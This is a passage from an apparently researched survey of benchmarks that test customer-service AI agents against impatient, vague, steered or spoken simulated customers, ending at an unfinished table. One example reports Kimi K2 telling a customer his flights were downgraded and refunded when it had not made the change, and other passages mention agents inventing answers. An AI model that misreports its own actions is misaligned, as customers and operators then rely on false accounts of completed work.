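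Several of these failures involve the step limit, which a real service might set differently. The limit seems to explain part of the gap between customers. When Shim and colleagues raised it to 50 for the two weakest agents on MultiWOZ, Qwen3-30B's loss from digression shrank from 21 points to 13, and its loss from incomplete messages shrank from 22 to 13.5. They nevertheless concluded that the limit did not explain the gap.

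### Two difficulties at once

Real customers can be difficult in more than one way at once. Shim and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini with every pair of behaviours. The table compares its success rate on τ-bench with the rate expected if the losses from each behaviour alone were added together.

| Pair of behaviours | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable requests and impatience | 41.3% | 40.9% |
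| Unavailable requests and incomplete messages | 41.6% | 40.0% |
| Unavailable requests and digression | 35.7% | 36.8% |
| Impatience and incomplete messages | 45.0% | 38.1% |
| Digression and incomplete messages | 39.4% | 34.6% |
| Digression and impatience | 39.1% | 33.8% |

Impatience and incomplete messages each barely lowered the agent's score, but together they lowered it by more than seven points. Testing one behaviour at a time would miss this effect, and the combination is common, as when an annoyed customer types fragments into a chat window. The two lowest scores came from pairing digression with impatience or with incomplete messages. They matter less in practice because the researchers consider these unlikely combinations, since people in a hurry rarely make small talk.

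The result also depends on how the simulator produces the behaviour. When Shim and colleagues only described impatience and incomplete messages in the simulated customer's instructions, GPT-4.1-mini completed 92.4% of MultiWOZ tasks, compared with 80.1% under their full simulator. Human judges found the full simulator's behaviour more realistic in about 70% of comparisons, so a test that relies on a one-line description may make an agent look more robust than it is.

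### Agents that hand off too readily

The agents in the main experiment had no tool for handing conversations off to human staff. In an earlier trial of 240 τ-bench conversations for each type of customer, GPT-4.1-mini handed off 17 conversations with cooperative customers, 58 with customers who asked for something unavailable and 87 with impatient customers. GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 showed the same pattern. Shim and colleagues therefore removed the tool, along with the eight tasks in which a hand-off was the correct outcome, so that the results would also apply to services without human staff on call.

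GPT-4.1-mini's almost unchanged score of 45.1% with impatient customers therefore reflects only how it performs when it cannot hand them to a person. With the tool available, it handed off more than a third of them. Some of those customers would have been glad of that. But a business that had planned its staffing around tests with cooperative customers would receive about five times as many hand-offs from impatient customers as it expected, and those customers might then wait in a queue.

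### What the average conceals

Suppose that 60% of an agent's customers are cooperative and 10% show each of the four difficult behaviours. These shares are invented, but they show how little an average can reveal. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on τ-bench would be

0.6 × 45.5 + 0.1 × (41.7 + 39.5 + 45.1 + 45.4) = 44.5%.

That is one percentage point below its rate with cooperative customers alone, a difference most buyers would ignore. Among 1,000 customers, it would mean about ten more failures, six of them among the 100 who digress and nearly all the rest among the 100 who ask for something unavailable.

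The contrast is sharper for Qwen3-235B on MultiWOZ, where the same mix lowers its average success rate from 77.8% to 72.6%, while the failure rate for digressing customers rises from 22% to 43%. A business that tracks only its overall success rate could therefore fail one group almost twice as often as the rest without finding out.

### Angry, impatient and vague shoppers

In *ECom-Bench*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as the agent with customers who were calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague, which gives eight combinations. The benchmark has 53 tasks based on real conversations about home appliances and furniture. For this experiment, they chose 20 on which they expected the customer's character to matter.

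| Customer | Success rate | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, patient, clear | 58.3% | 30% |
| Angry, patient, clear | 55.0% | 30% |
| Calm, impatient, clear | 48.1% | 20% |
| Angry, impatient, clear | 46.6% | 25% |
| Calm, patient, vague | 45.0% | 20% |
| Angry, patient, vague | 45.0% | 30% |
| Calm, impatient, vague | 45.0% | 20% |
| Angry, impatient, vague | 40.0% | 10% |

Anger alone made little difference, as in Shim and colleagues' τ-bench results for GPT-4.1-mini. Vagueness lowered the score by 13 points, and all three characteristics together lowered it by 18. The agent solved about six of the 20 tasks every time for the easiest customer and about two for the most difficult, a fall in pass^3 from 30% to 10%. With so few tasks, the order of the middle rows means little. The researchers picked tasks they thought were sensitive to the customer's character, so the average drop over all 53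 tasks would probably be smaller.

Wang and colleagues suggest that anger led the agent to make up answers instead of calling tools, and that vague customers didn't supply the terms it needed for a search. They write that impatient customers left before giving all the necessary information. A goal-alignment check would have excluded those conversations. Real customers do leave early, and this experiment includes that behavior, which Shim and colleagues deliberately removed. But it can't distinguish failures caused by the agent's mistakes from those caused by the customer leaving early.

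### Newer models

The models in both experiments are now old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and the others from 2025. The broadest comparison of newer models is RUT-Bench, which Yang, Xu and colleagues published in *Beyond Ideal Instruction* in June 2026. It tests 19 models on 234 tasks in areas such as healthcare, finance and travel. Each task has one version with an ideal customer and six with a difficult one. The table shows success rates in per cent for four of the strongest models.

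| Customer's behaviour | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 44.0 | 44.9 | 44.4 | 41.9 |
| Switches goals | 41.5 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 37.6 |
| Contradicts earlier conditions | 40.2 | 35.5 | 32.1 | 32.5 |
| Gives too much information | 38.5 | 37.6 | 35.9 | 33.8 |
| Is impatient or hostile | 37.2 | 38.9 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| Mentions options that don't exist | 35.5 | 32.1 | 30.3 | 19.7 |
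| Leaves out details | 24.8 | 28.6 | 24.8 | 23.5 |

Agents score low even with ideal customers because the grading is strict. An agent must reach the right end state and make every essential tool call in a permitted order. The most common error among the models Yang and colleagues examined was calling tools in the wrong order, often by changing a record without first looking it up. Some agents that fail on RUT-Bench might therefore pass on τ-bench, so the relative drops in score from ideal to difficult customers are more informative than the scores themselves.

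Newer models still do worse with difficult customers. When the customer added irrelevant information, GPT-5.4's success rate fell by 13% in relative terms, the same drop GPT-4.1-mini had when customers digressed on τ-bench. The tests differ too much to establish that the newer model is no more robust, but the results don't suggest a large improvement. Models also have different weak points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost only 3% of its success with hostile customers, but more than half with customers who referred to options that don't exist.

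Missing details lowered GPT-5.4's success by far the most, cutting it by 44%. This figure needs careful interpretation because RUT-Bench's customer messages were written in advance, so the simulated customer can't respond to a clarifying question. The test's builders checked that the agent could infer each missing detail from the context, but asking before changing a record is often the right thing to do, and RUT-Bench gives the agent little credit for it.

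Vague requests did much less harm in a test where the customer could reply. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added ambiguity, contradictions, irrelevant details and changes of topic to the customer's messages in τ²-bench. Contradictions did the most harm, and ambiguity had only a limited effect. GPT-5.2's score fell from 81% to 72%, and the average over all the models tested fell from about 64% to 56%, a relative drop of 11%. The drop may be smaller with ordinary customers, because the researchers tuned the disturbances to do as much damage as possible to one strong model. Faulty tools did more harm, reducing GPT-5.2's score to 61%. These faults were far harsher than the mild ones in Rabanser and colleagues' experiment, which most agents withstood.

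Agents handling complaints can fail in a different way, by offering compensation before they understand the problem, which can cost the business money. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with simulated dissatisfied customers who revealed their grievance gradually. Agents often offered compensation too early, and they handled complaints much better when they had the full story from the start. Higher compensation did not make up for poor handling. Qwen3-32B offered 40% more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but received lower ratings. Stronger models kept more customers in the conversation. Among simulated airline customers, 46% gave up on GPT-4o mini, compared with 5% on GPT-5. A language model rated the agents on fairness and treatment of the customer, so the ratings don't show whether an agent would have issued the correct refund.

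### How closely the scripts match real customers

Researchers choose which difficult behaviours to script, and the choice affects what they find. *Context2Agent Bench* (November 2026) includes behaviours that the earlier tests mostly lack, such as giving a wrong date and correcting it in the next message, refusing at first to supply a detail, or repeatedly asking for a manager. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) raises the more basic objection that people design these customers by hand instead of deriving them from the full range of real behaviour.

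Real conversations informed the choice of behaviours in both RUT-Bench and the test by Shim and colleagues, who also copied the style of real short messages. But neither test reproduces how often each behaviour occurs in real conversations, and every simulated customer in their difficult conditions is difficult. Yang and colleagues classified 22.6% of a sample of 1,000 conversations with a general-purpose chatbot as non-ideal, with missing details the most common problem and hostility rare. People who contact an airline about a cancelled flight may well be angrier than those chatbot users.

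The model that plays the customer can matter more than the scripted behaviour. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested recent agents on 580 tasks with emotional customers who could walk out if dissatisfied. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 78.6% of attempts when GLM-5.2 played the customer and in 51.9% when an older Qwen model did, a difference of 27 points on the same tasks. In RUT-Bench, no scripted behaviour lowered any of the 19 models' scores by that much.

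## Simulated customers given personality traits

A script can make a simulated customer complain or digress at chosen moments, whereas a trait, such as impatience or confusion, affects everything the customer writes. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraitBasis, a method that produces traits by changing the internal calculations of the language model that plays the customer. It also presents τ-Trait, an extension of τ-bench that uses TraitBasis to make customers impatient, confused, sceptical or incoherent.

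### How TraitBasis works

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates in a series of layers before choosing the next word. Earlier research found that some styles of speaking correspond to directions in these numbers, so shifting the activations along one of these directions changes the tone of the text.

To find the direction for impatience, the researchers take four pairs of conversations. Both customers in a pair want the same thing and understand the situation equally well, but one is impatient and the other is calm. The researchers run each conversation through the model, record the activations at one layer and average them over all the words, which leaves one list of numbers per conversation. They then subtract the calm list from the impatient one and average the four differences:

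P = ¼ × the sum over the four pairs of (average activations, impatient − average activations, calm).

Anything the two conversations share, such as the topic, largely cancels out. One pair of conversations was too few, and using more than four pairs brought no improvement. Four are enough because the model has already learned from its training text how impatient people write, and the pairs are only needed to locate that knowledge.

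While the simulated customer is writing, the software adds the direction to the model's activations (h):

h ← h + αP,

where α sets the strength of the trait. Suppose a model used only two numbers per word, which averaged (3, 7) in the impatient conversations and (1, 7) in the calm ones. P would be (2, 0), and with α = 1.5 the software would add (3, 0) each time. Real models use thousands of numbers. To choose the layer, the researchers generated a ten-turn conversation for each candidate and asked five annotators which showed the trait most clearly. To blend two traits, they add both directions, each with its own strength.

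The method needs access to a model's activations, so He and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, as the customer. They consider it comparable to GPT-4o in this role when unsteered, but the choice of customer affected the results. With GPT-4o as the agent, switching the customer from GPT-4o to Llama lowered the success rate from 60.4% to 55% in retail and raised it from 44% to 55% in telecom.

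### Why prompted personas fade

Testers usually give a simulated customer a personality by describing it in the model's instructions. He et al. had annotators compare the first four and last four customer messages in ten-turn conversations. The trait had faded by the end in 94.3% of the conversations that relied on such instructions, compared with 22.9% of those steered with TraitBasis.

Training probably explains much of the fading. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) suggests that developers have optimized chat models to be highly agreeable and emotionally stable. A written persona has to overcome this tendency for the whole conversation, while each polite reply from the agent gives the simulated customer more polite text to imitate, whereas steering is applied again at every word. The same paper found that prompting worked better than steering on a personality questionnaire, but a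 questionnaire doesn't test whether a trait lasts for ten turns.

The size of the gap is less certain. GPT-4.1 played the prompted customers and Llama played the steered ones, so the two groups differed in model as well as method. When the researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-8B as the customer, the steered traits faded in 62.6% of conversations. A third of the original conversations also had customers who were meant to be neutral. Unless the researchers excluded these, the 94.3% includes at least 66 conversations in which annotators judged that a trait had faded even though the customer was not meant to have one.

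Some fading is realistic, because a customer whose problem is being solved may calm down. TraitBasis keeps pushing the customer towards impatience however well the agent behaves. In 52.4% of the steered conversations the trait grew stronger, which He and colleagues count as realistic escalation. The impatient customers in Shim and colleagues' simulator lose their temper only after particular triggers.

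### Where people and the AI judge disagreed

He and colleagues compared TraitBasis with written prompts and with two ways of training Llama on example customer messages. Fine-tuning adjusted the whole model using about 13,000 examples, and LoRA trained a small add-on for each trait using about 3,000. At least three people and Claude Sonnet 4 judged each item. Each cell below gives the people's result first and Claude's second.

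| Method | Realism (Elo rating) | Stronger version recognized | Trait faded | Both blended traits recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraitBasis | 1624 / 1547 | 97.5% / 95.0% | 22.9% / 33.2% | 62.5% / 21.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 1561 / 1585 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 65.7% / 56.6% | 51.9% / 54.4% |
| Written prompt | 1530 / 1533 | 75.0% / 77.5% | 94.3% / 84.5% | 37.9% / 70.4% |
| LoRA | 1285 / 1334 | 68.8% / 71.3% | 86.0% / 58.0% | not tested |

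TraitBasis's Elo rating, which is calculated from paired comparisons, is 63 points higher than fine-tuning's. This means that people would prefer TraitBasis in about 59% of direct comparisons. But each rating has a margin of error of more than 40 points, and the AI judge preferred fine-tuning. TraitBasis's lead on the test of recognizing the stronger version of a trait is even smaller. The scores were 97.5% and 95%, a difference of two pairs out of the 80 pairs of conversations that each method produced.

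The advantage in stability is much larger, and here the AI judge's ratings agreed with people's. On blended traits, people recognized both traits most often with TraitBasis and least often with written prompts, while the AI judge did the reverse. Its 21.7% for TraitBasis is little better than the 16.7% expected from guessing among the six possible pairs. He and colleagues conclude that the judge gave prompted customers credit for using words associated with a trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) similarly warns that AI judges may favor exaggerated personas because the trait is easier to detect. Developers who use an AI judge to choose a customer simulator could therefore choose the one that people find least convincing.

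Human annotators recognized some traits in a blend more often than others. When TraitBasis combined impatience with incoherence, annotators recognized the impatience in 95% of conversations and the incoherence in 42.5%. Prompting blended this pair much less evenly, with impatience recognized in 100% of conversations and incoherence in 2.5%.

The human ratings are also limited because annotators compared simulators only with one another, never with real customers. Their instructions listed "noticeable escalation" as a sign of impatience, which favours a method whose simulated customers tend to escalate.

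### τ-Trait and its results

τ-Trait covers the airline and the shop from τ-bench and adds a telecom company and a telehealth service. The telecom agent has 17 tools and a database of customers, devices, services, bills and support tickets. The telehealth agent has 22 tools and nine tables of records. Claude Sonnet 4 generated the data and wrote the tools, which the researchers checked by hand. People wrote the first tasks and a language model expanded them to 35 for the two new domains together.

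Each agent attempted every task three times. The table shows the change in its success rate, in per cent, when the customer had a trait.

| Domain | Agent | Confusion | Impatience | Scepticism | Incoherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GLM-4.5 | −16.9 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −12.2 | −13.2 |
| Airline | GPT-4o | −5.0 | −4.4 | −6.7 | −6.7 | −5.7 |
| Airline | Kimi K2 | −9.5 | −6.2 | −11.8 | −7.1 | −8.7 |
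| Airline | GPT-5 | −19.2 | −22.5 | −22.5 | −17.5 | −20.4 |
| Retail | GLM-4.5 | −5.4 | −2.6 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Retail | GPT-4o | −34.2 | −25.9 | −29.2 | −22.9 | −28.1 |
| Retail | Kimi K2 | −45.7 | −31.2 | −21.9 | −21.4 | −30.0 |
| Retail | GPT-5 | −44.1 | −62.6 | −23.3 | −28.3 | −39.6 |
| Telecom and telehealth | GLM-4.5 | −16.8 | −3.9 | +0.8 | −2.3 | −5.5 |
| Telecom and telehealth | GPT-4o | −14.0 | −16.9 | −11.5 | −8.7 | −12.8 |
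| Telecom and telehealth | Kimi K2 | −18.1 | −14.7 | −11.4 | −4.5 | −12.2 |
| Telecom and telehealth | GPT-5 | −30.0 | −11.5 | −24.5 | −13.5 | −19.9 |

The most damaging trait varied across agents and domains. Confusion caused the largest loss in seven of the twelve rows, and its average loss of about 22% exceeded the 18% for impatience, the trait in the paper's title. GPT-5 lost the most on average in every domain, and its largest single loss, 62.6%, came with impatient shoppers.

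That figure is hard to reconcile with other tests. GPT-4.1-mini's performance barely dropped with impatient customers in Shim and colleagues' version of τ-bench, and the later GPT-5.4's success rate fell by only about 15% with impatient or hostile customers in RUT-Bench. GPT-5 may ask for more confirmations, so that impatient shoppers leave before the last one, but He and colleagues don't test this or any other explanation. Until someone repeats the result, it is weak evidence that the stronger model is more fragile.

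The health results rest on especially little data. Probably about 20 of the 35 new tasks concern telehealth, and the table pools them with the telecom tasks. Across the two domains, GPT-4o succeeded in roughly 45 of 105 attempts with an unsteered customer, so its 8.7% loss with incoherent customers amounts to about four conversations. The table can't show whether the loss came from patients or telecom customers, and a missed medical appointment may matter much more than a wrong phone plan.

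### Percentages of what

The paper's summaries don't agree with its table, which is the better guide. He, Kumar and colleagues (2025) released the first version in October under the same title and put the average loss at 2–30%, which matches the row averages before the researchers added GPT-5. The published abstract gives 4–20%, although the averages now run from 2.1% to 39.6% and three of the four retail averages are above 20%. The published text also still gives 46% as the largest loss.

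The caption in the first version labeled its figures only as a "delta", which could mean either percentage points or a relative drop. GPT-4o completed 55% of retail tasks with the unsteered Llama customer, so a relative drop of 28.1% would leave it at about 40%, while a drop of 28.1 percentage points would leave it at 27%.

A second experiment in the published version helps show whether the reported losses are relative or percentage-point drops. He and colleagues had the steered model rewrite 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool calls, so that the customer's messages showed a trait. GPT-4o's four losses were 64.41%, 67.80%, 40.68% and 50.85%, which match 38/59, 40/59, 24/59 and 30/59 to two decimal places. Kimi K2's losses are whole numbers of sixtieths. Relative drops from starting scores of 59% and 60% would produce these values, whereas 600 attempts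 could not produce a fall of 64.41 percentage points. The τ-Trait table has the same caption in this version, so its figures are probably relative drops too.

In their worked example, He and colleagues compare the steered customer with τ-bench's default customer, which was GPT-4 in the original test. If the starting scores in the table also came from a customer played by a different model, some of the change reflects the switch in models rather than the added traits. GPT-4o's retail score fell by a relative 9% when the customer changed from GPT-4o to unsteered Llama, before any trait was added. In telecom the same switch raised the score, so it could hide part of the damage done by the traits. The airline figures are also less reliable if τ-Trait kept the original 50 tasks, since Princeton lists faults in 24 of them.

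The researchers also have a commercial interest in showing that agents fail with difficult customers, because they work for Collinear AI, which sells agent testing. Three weeks after the first version of their paper appeared, Together AI's *Dynamic AI agent testing for the real world with Collinear Simulations* (2025) presented TraitMix, a Collinear product based on the same method. The commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, and He and colleagues provide the example conversations and scripts that others would need to repeat them.

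### Whether the customer still gave the details

He and colleagues do not report a goal-alignment check like the one Shim and colleagues used. An example from He and colleagues shows why such a check matters. The simulated customer, Omar Davis, is short of money and wants to downgrade all his business-class flights to economy. With the default customer, Kimi K2 found five such bookings, proposed downgrading them all and passed. The sceptical customer gave his customer number but objected to giving his reservation numbers. Kimi K2 then submitted an update for one reservation, with the cabin still entered as "business", and the conversation ended after it told him that he was now in economy and had saved $6,594.

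The agent is clearly at fault because it entered the wrong cabin and reported a change it had not made. It could also have used the customer number to find the other bookings. A real customer in Omar Davis's position would be expecting a refund that nobody was going to issue. He et al. conclude that agents give up too soon on customers who withhold details but would supply them if pressed.

But the customer had also changed. His hidden instruction described him as a bit angry but willing to cooperate, while the steered version told the agent he would give his customer number and cooperate no further. Some real customers behave that way, so this is a reasonable stress test, but it no longer compares the same customer in two moods.

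GLM-4.5 kept about 98% of its retail success with steered shoppers, which suggests that missing details are not the main cause of failure in retail tasks. If steered shoppers had often permanently refused to give essential details, no agent could have done nearly as well with them as with unsteered ones. An agent that handled the conversation well could therefore probably get the details, at least in the tasks GLM-4.5 could already solve.

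The results on the rewritten tool-call tasks are less reassuring. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 56% and Kimi K2's by 66%, far more than in τ-Trait. The steered model was supposed to preserve the meaning of each task, but if it dropped a detail, the agent could not get it by asking, because the customer's messages were already written. Checking the rewritten messages could show how much of the drop comes from missing information.

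### Traits that interfere with one another

The columns of the τ-Trait table also depend on the assumption that steering a customer towards impatience changes only impatience. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this kind of assumption with the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They found that steering one trait consistently changed others in two models about the size of Llama 3.1 8B. When they adjusted the steering directions so that none had any component along another, the side effects remained and the steering sometimes became weaker.

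He and colleagues blend traits by adding their directions together, and suggest making the directions independent as future work. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, report that addition fails when several traits interfere, and propose separating the directions one after another. This may improve control, but Bhandari and colleagues' results suggest that it won't fully isolate a trait. An "impatient" shopper in τ-Trait may also be more confused or less agreeable than the calm one, so the table is better evidence that agents do worse with steered customers than it is for a ranking of the four traits.

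Interference from a trait could even change what the simulated customer wants. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) raises this problem for simulated users of recommendation systems, where developers assume that a trait meant to control how long someone browses won't affect what that person likes. In the shop, an impatient customer might accept a refund to a gift card to finish sooner, although the hidden instruction named a credit card. The agent would then fail the end-state check even though it did what the customer asked.

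Steering also works better for some traits than for others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) examined 53 traits in two models and found that steering mostly amplified exaggerated and undesirable styles. In the smaller model, hyperbole and impoliteness were the most steerable traits, while steering did not increase respectfulness at all. This suits tests with rude customers, but it risks turning ordinary impatience into caricature. The wording of the prompt can also interfere with steering. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality descriptions in a prompt consistently overrode steering, although in the Omar Davis example steering overrode the instruction to cooperate. Many τ-bench instructions describe the customer's mood, so the strength of a steered trait may vary from task to task.

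Such customers may be rare. He and colleagues say they chose the four traits by analysing real conversations. Yet when they sampled 20,000 conversations from two collections of support dialogues to train their comparison models, the traits rarely appeared, and they had to duplicate or rewrite examples of the strongest cases. The 28% loss in retail therefore applies, at most, to the few shoppers who behave like the steered ones, and a business should not expect it across all its customers.

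### Prompted personas with newer models

Newer models may be better at staying in character without steering. In *AgentPersonaBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 model configurations in October 2026 on 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits. Each model received a profile with hundreds of attributes, then an everyday errand that depended on at least one attribute without mentioning it. For example, a model playing a vegan had to order a meal when nobody had mentioned diet. The benchmark stages each errand in up to four settings, which for the meal order are a questionnaire, a chat in which an assistant keeps suggesting salmon, a restaurant website and a desktop application. Software checks most results from what the model did, such as what it put in the shopping cart.

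The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, kept to the persona in 84.7% of tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did so in more than 82%. But when Huang and colleagues ran the same errand in all four settings, models passed every version only 37.9–64.3% of the time. Profiles that required several traits at once were also harder to maintain. These results weaken the claim that a written persona must fail, but most of the tasks concern interests and habits, such as being vegan, which a model can maintain through a chat without being unpleasant. The benchmark therefore does not show whether the newest models can stay impatient for ten turns.

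In *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, August 2026), researchers at PayPal used written personas to test a customer-support agent that runs on GPT-5.2. They turned scores on the Big Five personality traits into instructions for the simulated customer. For example, a customer with very low agreeableness and high neuroticism is aggressive. They combined five tasks, such as cancelling a pending payment or withdrawing money to a bank account, with four types of customer (impatient, analytical, aggressive and anxious), and ran 19 of the 20 combinations.

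An AI judge read one conversation for each combination of personality and request. It failed the agent in two, where the impatient and the aggressive customer asked for recent transactions. Agarwal and colleagues report that personality predicted which conversations the judge failed. They then ran every combination another 16 times and checked whether the agent reached the required end state. It did in 294 of 304 attempts. The agent had no failures in 64 attempts with the impatient customer. Five of the ten failures came from the 80 attempts with the aggressive customer, but differences this small could be due to chance. When the aggressive customer asked about a refund, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts, which gives an estimated chance of only 23% that eight attempts would all succeed (pass^8).

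Agarwal and colleagues included no cooperative customer for comparison, so their results do not measure a drop in performance like those in τ-Trait. The customers may also have been too mild. The AI judge rated how well each one kept to its persona, and the aggressive customer scored lowest on average, which is consistent with chat models being poor at staying unpleasant.

Personality had a clearer effect on the length of the conversation. When the task was to pay outstanding bills, the impatient, analytical and aggressive customers finished within four steps, while the anxious one kept asking for clarification and used all 15. A withdrawal used about 23,000 tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) with the aggressive customer and 187,000 with the anxious one. These figures come from single conversations, but they suggest a risk that the success rate doesn't show: a service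 that limits conversation length to save money could cut off anxious customers whose requests the agent would otherwise have completed. Agarwal and colleagues describe their personas as stress tests and have not checked whether real people with the same personalities would affect the agent the same way.

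## Simulated phone calls with noise, accents and interruptions

The simulated customers described so far all typed their messages, so the agent received a booking code exactly as the customer wrote it. On a phone call, the customer's pronunciation, background noise, the phone line and the agent's speech recognition can all affect whether the agent gets the code right.

Names, email addresses and codes cause the most trouble because an agent can't infer them from context. If a passing bus drowns out one word of "I'd like to return the water bottle", the agent can usually guess it, but it can't guess the fourth letter of a confirmation code. Callers therefore have to spell these details out, and the chance of an error grows with each character. If an agent recognized 97% of spoken characters (an invented figure) and its errors were independent, it would get a six-character code right in 83%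 of calls (0.97⁶) and a 20-character email address right in only 54%. One wrong character is enough to fail an identity check, and an agent that can't identify the caller can't change their order or flight.

Callers also hesitate, correct themselves and talk over the agent. In a chat, the customer sends a finished message, but on the phone the agent has to judge whether a pause means the caller has finished or is still looking for an order number.

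### How τ-Voice simulates a caller

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the spoken part of τ³-bench, measures how much noise, accents and interruptions lower agents' performance. It reuses 278 tasks from τ²-bench (114 for a shop, 50 for an airline and 114 for a telecom company) and checks for the same end states, so readers can compare a spoken call with a typed conversation about the same task.

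GPT-4.1 writes the caller's words. It adds "um" and "uh", keeps answers short and writes "at" instead of the @ sign. A speech synthesizer then reads the text in one of seven voices. The software mixes in background recordings such as traffic or chatter, and adds a sudden noise, such as a barking dog, about once a minute. The caller may also cough, or say "hold on" to someone else in the room.

Next, the software reduces the audio to telephone quality, which removes high frequencies that help listeners tell an "S" from an "F". It sometimes muffles the voice, as if the caller had moved away from the phone, and deletes about 2% of the audio. The simulated line switches between good and bad spells, so the losses come in clusters, as on a weak mobile connection.

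The simulation sends audio in both directions in slices of a fifth of a second, so the caller and the agent can speak at the same time. The caller normally waits for one second of silence before answering. While the agent is talking, one language model checks every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt, and another decides whether the caller should murmur "mm-hmm". If the agent interrupts, the caller keeps talking for a second and then stops. The simulation can pause while these models run because the voice systems it tests measure time by the audio rather than by the clock.

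The simulated caller reads a transcript of the agent's speech instead of listening to it. Reviewers could understand the agent in all 91 calls they checked, so this probably has little effect on the scores. However, a real caller beside a busy road might mishear even a clear voice.

### Results on 278 tasks

Ray and colleagues tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all released between December 2025 and February 2026. They told the agents to have callers spell names, emails and customer numbers letter by letter. "Clean" calls had American voices, no background noise and no interruptions, but still had telephone sound quality. "Realistic" calls had all the disturbances. The table gives success rates in per cent, with clean calls first. The average weights the three domains equally.

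| Agent | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, typed, with reasoning | 81 | 83 | 90 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1, typed, without reasoning | 76 | 53 | 34 | 54 |
| xAI, spoken | 48 / 39 | 46 / 36 | 58 / 40 | 51 / 38 |
| OpenAI, spoken | 71 / 45 | 48 / 40 | 28 / 21 | 49 / 35 |
| Google, spoken | 45 / 30 | 28 / 30 | 20 / 18 | 31 / 26 |

Even in clean audio, the best voice agent scored 34 points below GPT-5 working in text. Part of that gap is due to reasoning time rather than speech, because GPT-5 could reason at length before each reply, while a voice agent has to answer within a second or two. GPT-4.1, which also worked in text but without such reasoning, scored only three points higher than xAI's voice agent did in clean audio, and far lower on the telecom tasks.

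The drop in success from clean to realistic calls is a better measure of the effect of difficult audio. Google's agent completed 17% fewer tasks on realistic calls than on clean ones, and the other two completed 24–28% fewer. Ray and colleagues ran the retail tasks twice, and on those tasks the drop was statistically significant for all three agents.

### Scores of newer voice agents

Voice agents have improved quickly since then. In Sierra's *𝜏-voice* announcement, the best score rises from 30% for an OpenAI model of August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. The rise from the previous best, 38%, took about two months, and Sierra credits it to a voice model that reasons before it acts. These appear to be scores for realistic calls, since the 38% matches the figure in the table.

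The 67% score is uncertain because Artificial Analysis ran the test itself and got 52.1% for the same model, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a news article from May 2026. The two organizations' scores for three older models differ by at most four points, so a general difference in difficulty doesn't explain the gap.

By late 2026 the best scores were close to the 85% that GPT-5 achieved in text. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed Phonic 1.1 at 82.8%, Gemini 4 Live at 75.0%, GPT-Live-1 with the Astra model at 74.5% and Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6%. These figures probably come from the original version of the test, because GPT-Realtime-2 still has the 39.8% it had in May. Some of the rise may come from developers tuning their models to the test, since the tasks are public and Sierra supplies a script that generates caller voices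 equivalent to the official ones.

Gemini 3.8 Live scored 30.1% on τ-Voice, but it completed 94.6% of simpler tasks, such as booking a dental check-up, in calls with paid participants. The 94.6% excludes calls in which the participant strayed from the assigned task. An agent that fails most τ-Voice calls may therefore still work well for a business whose customers make simple requests.

### Noise, accents and interruptions one at a time

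Ray and colleagues added the disturbances to the clean retail calls one group at a time to separate their effects. "Noise" includes muffling and lost audio, and "turn-taking" covers interruptions, murmurs, coughs and remarks to other people. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 71 | 48 | 55 |
| Noise | 40 | 67 | 46 | 51 |
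| Accents | 44 | 60 | 30 | 44 |
| Turn-taking | 33 | 57 | 52 | 47 |
| Everything together | 30 | 45 | 39 | 38 |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but xAI's agent lost 18 points while Google's lost only one. Turn-taking lowered the scores of Google's and OpenAI's agents most. OpenAI's lead over xAI shrank from 23 points in clean audio to six with all the conditions combined, so a buyer who tested only clear calls would overestimate OpenAI's advantage.

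xAI's agent did better with all the disturbances than with accents alone, which is odd, because noise should not make an accent easier to understand. Each figure rests on 114 calls, so chance could produce a nine-point difference. It is a much less likely explanation for the 18-point fall.

The accent figures also reflect other characteristics of the voices. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a set of voices adapted from Sierra's. Four of the five in the diverse group have strong accents, from Bangladesh, Sichuan, western India and French-speaking Senegal, and the fifth is a woman in her eighties who needs help with technology. The Bangladeshi man speaks slowly and sounds far from the phone, while the Senegalese man is hurried and slightly annoyed. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) object in *EVA-Bench*, a competing test, that this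 design mixes accent with personality. Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative because a synthesizer imitated the accents.

### How the calls failed

Two raters labelled the first critical error in each of 91 failed calls. Some calls came from tasks that two text models completed but most voice agents failed even in clean audio. The rest came from tasks that most voice agents completed in clean audio but failed in realistic audio.

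| First critical error | Tasks failed even in clean audio | Tasks failed only in realistic audio |
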